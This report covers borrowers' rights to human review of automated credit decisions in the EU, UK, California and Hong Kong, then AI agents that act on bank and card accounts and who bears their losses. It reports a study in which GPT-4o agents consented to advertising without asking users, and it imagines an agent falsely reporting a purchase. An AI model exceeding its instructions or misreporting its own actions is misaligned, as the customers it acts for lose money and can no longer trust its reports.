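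National governments accepted only part of the proposal. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), their April compromise kept the prohibition but added the Commission's reading of "necessary" to the preamble. That reading matters more to a refused borrower than the dispute over prohibition and permission, because the borrower would no longer be able to argue that automation was unnecessary when the lender's staff could have made the decision. The borrower could still ask for a review.

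None of this is law yet, and the 2016 wording applies until the EU institutions agree. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position in October. Duball, in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reported on 23 November that talks with the European Parliament had not begun. The commissioner responsible hoped that Parliament would settle its position in the first quarter of 2027, while one parliamentary adviser expected its negotiations to run past February.

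### When a credit score is the decision

Lenders often buy scores from a credit bureau. The bureau can say that it only calculates a number, and the lender can say that its employee made the decision, which leaves the applicant with no automated decision to challenge.

The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, when it held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to a German applicant, who then asked SCHUFA, a large credit bureau, to explain the score and delete some of the data behind it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

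Lenders and applicants can still disagree about how strongly a lender relies on a score. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a cut-off is plainly using the score to decide. The score's role is less clear if the lender refuses 60 of every 100 after staff have weighed income and existing debts, and only the lender has the records that would show how much the score mattered.

A second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), dealt with explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found the customer's finances inadequate. In February 2025, the Court ruled that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, but the company could tell them how different data would have changed the outcome. If it claims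 that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

### Rights written for borrowers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), known as the Consumer Credit Directive, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The right therefore does not depend on what counts as "solely" automated. The borrower can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, express their point of view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive covers most personal loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

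The Consumer Credit Directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. But a directive works through national laws, so a borrower in a country that is late in passing one generally can't enforce the directive against a private lender. National laws may also be vague. In slides on the German draft, Muller noted that it included all of the directive's duties on credit assessments but left the duty to explain decisions unspecified.

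Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. The article doesn't entitle a refused borrower to ask for anything. Borrowers could benefit if it leads lenders to employ better reviewers, but it doesn't guarantee that the reviewers have any information the model lacks.

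This duty was due to begin in August 2026. A compromise text, covered in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The Council adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

### Britain, California and Hong Kong

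Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, lenders have been able to make most automated decisions without relying on one of Article 22's three exceptions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Lenders must tell applicants about a significant automated decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. British borrowers therefore have a right to human review but very little power to refuse automation.

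These safeguards apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". The new text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, requires anyone judging this to consider how far profiling produced the decision. If an employee confirms whatever outcome the credit score indicates, that would be weak evidence of human involvement.

California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed test of human involvement. From 1 January 2027, its rules will apply to businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, including lending. The rules don't apply if the person making the decision knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result.

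Californians can opt out of these automated decisions unless the business offers a human appeal. To qualify for this exception, the business must appoint a reviewer who understands the system's output and has authority to overturn the decision. It must also explain clearly how to appeal and let the consumer submit supporting information, which the reviewer must consider.

Most lenders will probably choose to offer an appeal rather than an opt-out because it creates less work. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the software would approve 7,000 of them. If 2% of all applicants opt out, staff must assess 200 applications from scratch, but if 2% of the 3,000 refused applicants appeal, staff handle only 60 cases. An appeal may also suit many borrowers better, since they keep the chance of an automated approval and can get a second decision if the software refuses them. An opt-out is more useful to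 people who object to the software analysing them at all.

In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked banks to let customers opt out of generative AI and request human intervention, as far as practicable, while the technology was at an early stage. Where a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should provide a way to request a review. This guidance covers only generative AI, so it wouldn't help a borrower turned down using a conventional credit-scoring model, which doesn't generate text or images.

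| Rule | What it applies to | What a refused borrower can ask for | Position on 6 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions by software alone | A human decision, or a review if an exception applies | In force, with an amendment pending |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review | Start date of 20 November 2026, through national laws |
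| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, including credit scoring | Nothing directly | Starts on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond and a review | In force |
| California's rules | Technology that replaces human judgement | An opt-out or a human appeal, as the business chooses | Bind businesses from 1 January 2027 |
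| Hong Kong's guidance | Banks' use of generative AI with customers | An opt-out where practicable, or a review | Issued in August 2024 |

### A refused borrower in Europe

Suppose a self-employed photographer applies online for a €10,000 loan to buy a family car. The lender's software rejects the application within seconds because of three missed payments, all during a hospital stay.

The lender must tell the photographer about the refusal without delay, disclose that the assessment used automated processing, and explain the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. The photographer could argue that Article 22 prohibited the refusal, but the lender will probably reply that automation was necessary for the contract. Winning that argument might take years, so asking for a human review is more practical.

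Before doing so, the photographer should ask for an explanation. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a useful answer would be that the score would have passed without the three missed payments, rather than just "Your score was too low", which the photographer could not act on. If the score came from a bureau and the lender drew strongly on it, the photographer can ask the bureau for an explanation too. This matters if the data is wrong, because other lenders may also be using it.

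The next step is to explain the missed payments. A hospital letter is the obvious evidence, but the directive bars lenders from using health data to assess creditworthiness. It is unclear what a cautious reviewer would do with one the photographer volunteered. The photographer would be safer sending bank statements that show their income stopping for three months and then recovering.

The lender must then review the assessment and the decision, but it doesn't have to approve the loan. If it refuses again, the photographer can complain to the data protection authority, use the national scheme for resolving credit disputes, or go to court. A court can enforce the right to a review, but enforcing that right doesn't require the lender to lend the €10,000.

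### The same borrower in California

If the photographer applied for the same car loan in California in January 2027, the new rules would probably not help. Lending counts as a significant decision under them, but the state's privacy law excludes personal information that a financial company handles under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That act covers people who apply for credit for personal or household purposes, even if the lender refuses them, so ordinary household loans largely fall outside the state law.

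The photographer would have to rely on federal law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally requires the lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of a completed application, and it entitles the applicant to the specific reasons. Another federal law lets the photographer dispute mistakes in a credit report, but in this case the report is accurate. Neither law gives a general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

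The rules change if the photographer wants the $10,000 for work cameras. The federal exclusion doesn't cover business credit, so a lender large enough to fall under California's privacy law must give notice before it uses the software. The notice must explain how to opt out or appeal. If the lender offers an appeal, the photographer can submit bank statements, and the reviewer must consider them. The photographer can also ask how the software works and how the lender used its output.

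Even then, the privacy law separately excludes information that lenders use under federal credit-reporting rules. The state's rules might not cover a refusal based entirely on the photographer's credit report, but one based on the business's sales records would be easier to challenge.

Europe has almost the reverse gap. The Consumer Credit Directive protects people who borrow for private purposes, so it would cover the car but not the cameras. For the cameras, the photographer would have only the GDPR, and a lender could argue that Article 22 does not apply because an employee was involved in the decision. A borrower who reads that their region guarantees human review would need to check whether the guarantee covers the purpose of their loan.

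### How often people use these rights

Regulators in these places don't appear to publish how many borrowers ask for human review of an automated refusal, or how many succeed. The rights in the Consumer Credit Directive and California's rules are too new for such figures, but Article 22 has applied for more than eight years. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service reports how many complaints it receives and upholds for each type of product, but it doesn't separate complaints about automated decisions from complaints about human ones.

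At least a few people have pursued these rights in court for years. The Court of Justice issued its SCHUFA ruling more than five years after the dispute began in 2018, and few people who need a loan can wait that long.

A low number of requests for review wouldn't show that people were satisfied, just as a low opt-out rate wouldn't. Many refused borrowers will apply elsewhere, which is sensible if another lender answers in five minutes and a review takes two weeks. Applying elsewhere helps less when every lender buys its scores from the same bureau, so the people who most need a review may be those several lenders have already refused.

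Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 people in a year. Of these, 300 ask for a review, and staff reverse 60 refusals. The lender can report that one in five reviews succeeds. Staff then check 500 randomly chosen refusals that nobody challenged and find 25 they would reverse. At that 5% rate, about 485 of the 9,700 unchallenged refusals are mistaken. Human review has therefore corrected 60 of roughly 545 mistakes, or 11%.

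To make this calculation, a regulator would need each lender's count of automated refusals, review requests and reversals, and the review results for a random sample of unchallenged refusals. It should also track whether borrowers who won their reviews repaid, because reviewers make mistakes too.

To find where the process fails, the regulator could also ask how many refused borrowers received a notice of their rights, how many abandoned a request and how long reviews took. If lenders recorded the reason for each reversal, the regulator could distinguish those caused by wrong data from those caused by new information or a different judgement. A lender with many data errors should correct its records instead of waiting for borrowers to find the errors.

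### When refusing is too expensive

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that people can keep the outward signs of choice while losing the ability to understand, question and revise what they are choosing. Someone may accept a recommendation, or fail to appeal against a decision, because the system has already made one path look realistic and hidden the others. The paper also argues that legal and technical remedies usually start too late, because they help a person obtain the credit or job they were refused but don't address how that came to seem the right goal.

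This fits careers and education, the paper's main examples, better than a car loan. The photographer knows what they want and needs a fair decision. But the paper also lists creditworthiness among the things an AI system can define, and an applicant who learns how to raise their score still has no say in what the score measures.

A simpler problem is that borrowers who refuse automation may have to pay more or go without a loan. Suppose a lender that uses software to make decisions offers €10,000 over three years at 7%, and the only lender whose staff make the decisions charges 11%. Choosing the second lender would add about €670 in interest. Borrowers could do so, but few would pay that much to avoid the software. If every lender uses software to decide, refusing automation means going without the loan.

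Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and it usually isn't if the person can't refuse without suffering for it. A lender that turns away everyone who refuses automation would therefore struggle to rely on consent. But it can use the contract exception instead, which lets it make the automated decision without the borrower's agreement.

California forbids businesses to retaliate against people who use their privacy rights. This should stop a lender from refusing someone as punishment for opting out, but human assessment could still take longer. A borrower who needs a car to start a job on Monday can't wait three weeks for a decision, as one with savings could. *The Illusion of Opting* similarly argues that disadvantaged people have less room to recover when a system misdirects them.

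A regulator could measure how much opting out disadvantages borrowers by comparing the approval rates, interest rates and waiting times of those who opted out with those of similar borrowers who didn't. If the gaps were small, borrowers would have a real choice even if few of them opted out.

### How unused rights can change lenders

One reply to this criticism is that a right can protect people who never use it. A lender doesn't know which refused applicant will ask for an explanation, so it has to keep records that would let it explain any refusal. While setting up those records, it may discover that the model relies on outdated addresses or counts the same debt twice, and correcting those errors helps every applicant.

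The cost of the reviews themselves probably creates little of this pressure. If 250 people a year ask for a review, and each review takes an hour of staff time costing €60, the lender spends €15,000 a year, which is a small sum for a large lender.

Regulators can fine companies that don't properly explain automated refusals. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after one customer complained. The bank's software had rejected the customer's credit card application despite a high income and a good credit score, and the bank had answered the customer's questions with general remarks about scoring. The fine equaled the cost of 5,000 of the reviews in the example. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 for inadequate explanations of automated refusals.

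In 2025, SCHUFA announced a new score based on 12 criteria, which consumers would be able to calculate themselves. Supporters of these rights hope for this kind of change, but the announcement alone doesn't establish that the court rulings caused it, since SCHUFA also had commercial and political reasons to become more open.

Lenders can also respond by changing just enough to avoid the law. To avoid Article 22, for example, they could have an employee click "confirm" on each refusal and then call the decision human. Courts don't have to accept this. In a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, Amsterdam's appeal court found that the company hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. The Consumer Credit Directive removes most of the incentive to do this, because its right to a review applies whether or not an employee confirms the decision.

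Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, doubts that the directive's safeguards will help consumers much. The coming years should allow a better test than has been possible so far. If some countries introduce the rules later than others, researchers can compare how often lenders in each group wrongly refuse people, including people who never ask for a review. A fall in wrongful refusals in the countries that introduce the rules first would be good evidence that the right to ask for a review protects more borrowers than the few who use it.

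## AI agents with access to accounts: approvals, limits and liability

A customer with an AI agent may have to check dozens of decisions a month before they take effect, whereas a borrower who asks for human review wants a second look at one decision a lender has already made. Several American banks have also told customers that they are responsible for any loss if the agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it.

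### What agents can do with money

OpenAI told Sherwood News that the agent it added to ChatGPT in July 2025 asked permission before buying anything online and refused high-risk tasks such as banking. The company has since relaxed these limits in part, and Americans can now connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT so that it can review their spending and balances.

In November 2026, OpenAI also gave its personal agents, called Dots, a way to pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that the agent never gets the customer's card number and that every purchase requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the customer reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The service began with ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the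 United States. Steele adds that the goal is to give agents more control eventually.

The American broker Robinhood, which launched a credit card and a trading account for AI agents in May 2026, gives customers more freedom to skip approvals. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent does the shopping and collects a virtual card number at the checkout. The customer can approve each purchase in the app or turn approvals off and set a monthly limit instead. For trading, the customer puts money in a separate account, so the agent can't trade with the rest of their savings. In *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood promises trade approvals that are on by default. But in *Trading with your agent*, it warns that customers give up that check if they connect an outside agent and tell it to act without asking.

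| Service | What the agent can do | When the customer must approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's finance feature | Review spending and balances | When connecting the accounts |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Buy things by card | Every purchase |
| Robinhood's agentic card | Buy things by card | Every purchase, or none within a monthly limit |
| Robinhood's agentic trading | Trade from a separate account | Every trade by default, or none if the customer chooses |

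Many people skip these products and give an agent their bank password. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) covers an Axios investigation in which major American banks reported finding agents they had never vetted inside customers' accounts. Sharing a password this way breaks the banks' terms. The bank also can't set a separate limit for the agent, because it can't easily tell the agent from the customer.

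### How the controls work

With an approval prompt, the agent fills a basket and the app shows the customer the item, the seller and the total. The agent buys nothing unless the customer agrees, so it only advises. The details should come from the shop rather than the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood the order will probably describe it wrongly too.

A spending limit works even when the customer is absent. The customer sets a maximum, and the card issuer declines any charge larger than the amount left. The customer has no chance to stop individual purchases within the limit, which makes this locked execution. The issuer has to enforce the limit because an agent that misreads an instruction could also misread a limit. Robinhood lets the agent see the card's settings, while the customer changes them in the app.

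A signed instruction records what the customer authorised and makes any later alteration detectable. Google announced a system that uses such instructions, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. When the customer is present, the shop signs the basket to commit to the items and price, and the customer then signs the same basket on their device. When the customer will be away, they sign an instruction beforehand that sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. Google's example is an agent that buys concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. The payment network also receives information showing that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

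Signatures catch changes made after the customer has agreed. They can't show that the customer understood what they signed. The people who approved the fraudulent transfer at Bybit had no way to see what they were approving. Signatures also offer little protection when a request is vague. If the customer signed "find me a good laptop for under $1,000", almost any $999 laptop complies.

A delay gives the customer or the bank time to notice a problem. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay does little harm when an agent is paying a new contractor, but it would defeat the purpose of the concert-ticket instruction.

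The last safeguard is the ability to reverse a transaction. OpenAI keeps the customer's existing card protections for eligible disputes. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes how American Express has gone further by extending purchase protection to transactions carried out by agents. A customer who regrets buying shares, however, cannot have the trade reversed and can only sell them at the current price.

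### One purchase under a prompt and under a limit

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a replacement fridge water filter, which should cost about $40. One version of the service asks for approval before paying. The other pays without asking, up to a limit of $200 a month. The customer has made no other purchases that month.

| What goes wrong | Approval prompt | $200 monthly limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
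| The agent orders ten filters for $400 | Caught if the customer reads the total | Blocked |
| The agent orders the wrong model for $38 | Caught only if the customer knows the right model | Missed |
| The shop adds a free trial that later costs $12 a month | Easy to miss, because today's total is still $40 | Missed |
| The agent places the order twice | A second prompt should look odd | Missed |
| The shop is fake | Caught if the customer is suspicious of the name | Loss capped at $200 that month |
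| A hacker uses the agent for 20 purchases of $19 each | Caught at the first prompt if the customer is paying attention | Stopped after ten purchases, or $190 |

The approval prompt lets a customer catch every error in the table, but only if they read it and know what to look for. The limit blocks only the expensive errors, though it works even when the customer isn't paying attention. It protects less than it seems to because it renews each month, so a thief who takes $190 every month gets $2,280 in a year from someone who never reads their statements.

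Robinhood requires a spending limit only from customers who turn approvals off, but customers who keep them on would benefit from one too, because it still caps spending when they approve purchases without looking. Most households would probably be better off with a limit on all spending, plus a prompt for new sellers, recurring charges and anything over $50. If four of a household's 30 monthly purchases met any of those conditions, the customer would see four prompts a month and have some reason to read them. The Consumer Reports standard uses similar thresholds.

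### Agents and people on manipulative websites

The free trial in the example is a *dark pattern*, a design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents, people, and people supervising an agent cope with 16 kinds of dark pattern, such as pre-ticked boxes, hidden information and unnecessary steps.

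The first phase tested six agents. Four were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers connected to a browser. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were commercial products built to operate a computer. The researchers gave all the agents made-up personal details and told the four general-purpose models they could stop if they felt stuck or didn't want to continue. Real shoppers often escape a manipulative page by giving up on it, so a fair comparison had to let the agents do the same.

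Tang and colleagues recorded separately whether an agent noticed a dark pattern and whether it avoided it. They judged whether the agent had noticed by checking if the reasons it gave for its actions mentioned the manipulation. Agents often failed to recognise dark patterns, and even those that did tended to put finishing the task first. In one case, a GPT-4o agent whose task was to subscribe to a content creator concluded that it also had to agree to personalised advertising, and ticked the box without asking the user.

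This is a problem for any service that lets the agent decide when to ask the customer. An agent that treats the box as compulsory has no reason to show it to the customer. A rule that triggers a prompt for every payment, as in ChatGPT Wallet, doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but it wouldn't have covered this box, because agreeing to advertising isn't a payment.

In the second phase, the researchers compared the best agent with people working alone and with people who watched the agent and could take over at any time. People working alone fell for manipulative designs because they took mental shortcuts and clicked "agree" out of habit, while the agent fell for them because of blind spots in how it worked through a task. Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of these designs, but it also made the work more mentally demanding and narrowed supervisors' attention, so they still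 missed some.

The agents in this study are far weaker than those on sale in late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of how often Dots would fall for the same tricks. The finding about supervisors should hold for longer, because people haven't changed. The study also tested supervisors under favourable conditions, since they knew they were supposed to be watching. Someone who approves a purchase from their phone while cooking dinner sees only the final screen, not the steps that led to it.

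The researchers also defined success more strictly than a customer might. When a page made one option more prominent, they counted the trick as avoided only if the agent chose a different option, even though a shopper could reasonably want the prominent one.

### How often people approve

The most detailed public figures on approval prompts come from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. It cited this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

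But careful users would also approve most prompts if most of the proposed actions were sound. Like a lender's reversal rate, the approval rate doesn't show whether people rejected the actions they should have.

A 2026 Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to people shifting from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

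That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, and a test will often show within minutes that something has broken. A bank customer can't restore their balance that way after a transfer to a thief, and there is no visible failure when an agent pays $15 too much for a water filter. The experienced users are also those who liked Claude Code enough to keep using it, so some of the change may reflect who stayed.

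Many respondents to the Consumer Reports survey said they would be more comfortable with financial agents if they could approve each action in advance, though hardly any had used such an agent. They may want to approve the first few purchases but tire of doing so by the fiftieth, as many programmers apparently do.

Early customers of financial agents may not behave like typical customers. According to The Information, some people use Robinhood's agentic accounts to compare an agent's results with their own or to have several agents compete. These users have a good reason to leave the agents alone, because intervening would spoil the comparison.

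A wallet company could test whether customers read its prompts by occasionally showing an obviously wrong total and cancelling the purchase if the customer approved it. It would have to tell customers about these tests when they signed up. But a company might not want to find out, because prompts that make customers read carefully could also reduce its revenue. The Information notes that customers' trading activity produced most of Robinhood's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so prompts that slow down trading could lose it money, while Robinhood's terms make the customer pay for mistakes.

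### What the banks changed

In November 2026, Citi updated its online user agreement to make customers responsible for what outside AI tools do with their accounts. If a tool is hacked or leaks a customer's login details, the customer is also responsible for what the hackers do (Inteligencia, 2026, *AI Agent Liability*, summarising a TechCrunch report). PNC revised its terms the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October. The banks said they would not reverse transactions that automated assistants had started, even if they were mistakes.

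Citi's agreement treats everything a customer's AI agent does as if the customer had done it, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임* (송, 2026). American law protects customers against transfers they didn't authorise, but if the agent's acts count as the customer's own, the customer has no unauthorised transfer to dispute. The same report says Wells Fargo's new terms were due to take effect on 24 November.

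A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their banking credentials. Banks also have practical reasons for caution, because an agent that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks just like the customer to the bank. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at Truist, said he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would notice them (American Banker, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, 2026).

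Even if a bank recognises an AI agent, it may know what the agent spent but not what the customer asked for, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes. If a customer complains that they wanted one filter and got ten, the bank has no record of the original request. It would have to believe every such complaint or reject them all, and believing them all would invite fraud.

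### What American law covers

Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) calls the legal protections for agents' mistakes "murky". The protections are less clear for some losses than for others.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. A customer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days of finding out loses at most $50. The maximum rises to $500 after that, and customers who wait more than 60 days after receiving a statement to report the problem can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

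The law makes an exception when a customer gives someone else the card or login. If a customer lends a debit card to a relative who spends more than agreed, the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission.

It is unclear how the rules apply to software, because they define a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, meaning the customer made the transfer, or it could treat the AI company like a relative who borrowed the customer's card. Either way, a customer whose agent sends $3,000 to the wrong account would probably bear the loss, so the banks' new terms may not change much for simple mistakes.

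If a thief steals a customer's login from the AI company and takes $3,000, there is a good argument that the transfer was unauthorised, because the customer gave the login to the company and never gave the thief permission to use it. The customer should then lose no more than $50 if they report it promptly. Under Citi's terms as reported, they would lose all $3,000. But the act doesn't let customers sign away its protections, and in 2021 the CFPB also advised that a bank can't rely on a contract that removes them from customers who share account information with a third party. Citi's term on such losses, which looks like the harshest in its agreement, is therefore the most likely to fail in court.

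Credit card customers can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't what the shop had agreed to supply. If an agent buys a water filter from a fake shop, the customer can dispute the charge even though the agent placed the order. But if the agent orders the wrong model and the shop delivers it, the shop has done nothing wrong, and the customer will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

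Some losses involve no payment. At the conference American Banker covered, the moderator imagined an agent that falsely reports buying a plane ticket, leaving the customer to find out at the airport. The customer would have no charge to dispute, and the bank would have processed nothing. If the service required approval for every purchase, the customer might at least notice that they were never asked to approve the ticket.

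### How approval moves the loss to the customer

If an agent buys a water filter from a fake shop within a spending limit the customer set in advance, the customer can say that they only asked for a filter and the agent picked the seller. A customer who tapped "approve" has a weaker complaint, because the company can produce a record showing that they saw the seller's name and agreed. A signed basket makes this record more convincing, but the customer may still have had no better way than the agent to tell that the shop was fake.

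Robinhood tells card customers that the option to approve each purchase gives them "complete control", and that turning it off "is your decision". Customers are "solely responsible" whether it is on or off. The company also warns that agents' trades can be hard to monitor or stop in real time, but it makes customers responsible for monitoring them. This puts customers in the moral crumple zone described in the driving research, where they take the blame for a system they can barely control.

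Robinhood offers customers some real protections beyond its terms. At launch, Robinhood (2026) said its support staff could compare what a customer had asked for with what the agent did, and help settle disputes. The separate account also limits how much a trading customer can lose, as long as they put in only what they can spare. However, a promise of help protects customers less than a right to a refund would.

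### Whether the person who chose the agent should pay

Banks can reply that the customer chose the agent, gave it a password against the bank's terms and enjoyed the convenience. If the bank covered every loss, careful customers would pay higher fees because of the risks careless ones took, and nobody would have much reason to choose a safe agent.

This argument is strongest against a customer who gave an obscure program they found online full access to their account. It is weaker if the bank offers no safer way to connect an agent, such as a login that lets the agent view the account but not move money. It also assumes that customers can tell which agents are safe. Ward doubted that his bank's own systems could detect an agent at all, and customers have fewer means of testing agents than banks do.

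The AI company is usually better placed than either of them to prevent mistakes. In Affonso's simulation of shopping agents, correcting the agent's biases helped consumers more than any rate of overrides. Suppose a fault in an agent costs 10,000 customers $30 each, and fixing it would cost the company $100,000. The fix is worth making because it would save customers $300,000. But no customer will spend days investigating a $30 loss, and the company saves nothing by fixing the fault unless customers notice and leave. The company would fix the fault if it had to refund them.

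At the conference PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Customers can't count on providers doing this voluntarily. *AI in banking*, from the bank software vendor Backbase, quotes the view that consumer AI tools aren't built to put their mistakes right, and that many probably have arbitration clauses that block customers from getting redress. Banks use this to explain why customers will come to them for the money. It also makes the new terms worrying, because the customer bears the loss if the bank and the AI company both refuse to pay.

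Citi exempts customers who use its own AI agents from the extra liability. The bank can test its own software and see what the customer asked for, which is a fair reason to treat its agents differently. The exemption also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent over a competitor's, even if the competitor's makes fewer mistakes.

A reasonable division would make the customer responsible when the agent correctly follows a clear instruction, and the AI company responsible when the agent exceeds it or a thief breaks into the company's systems. The bank would pay for failures in its own checks and for transfers it allowed after the customer had told it to block the agent. Signed instructions would make this workable by showing what the customer had asked for. American Express's protection suggests that a card issuer will accept some of the risk when it has such a record and can enforce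 spending limits. However, card issuers earn a fee on each purchase that can help pay for refunds, while banks earn little or nothing from most transfers between accounts.

California is examining whether banks' terms unfairly shift losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). If regulators forced banks to cover losses from agents they can't identify or test, banks would have a strong reason to block outside agents. Customers would be safer from those agents but would be limited to whichever one their bank provided. Requiring banks to offer limited access, with a separate login and spending cap for each agent, would leave customers more choice and let banks tell who was spending the money.
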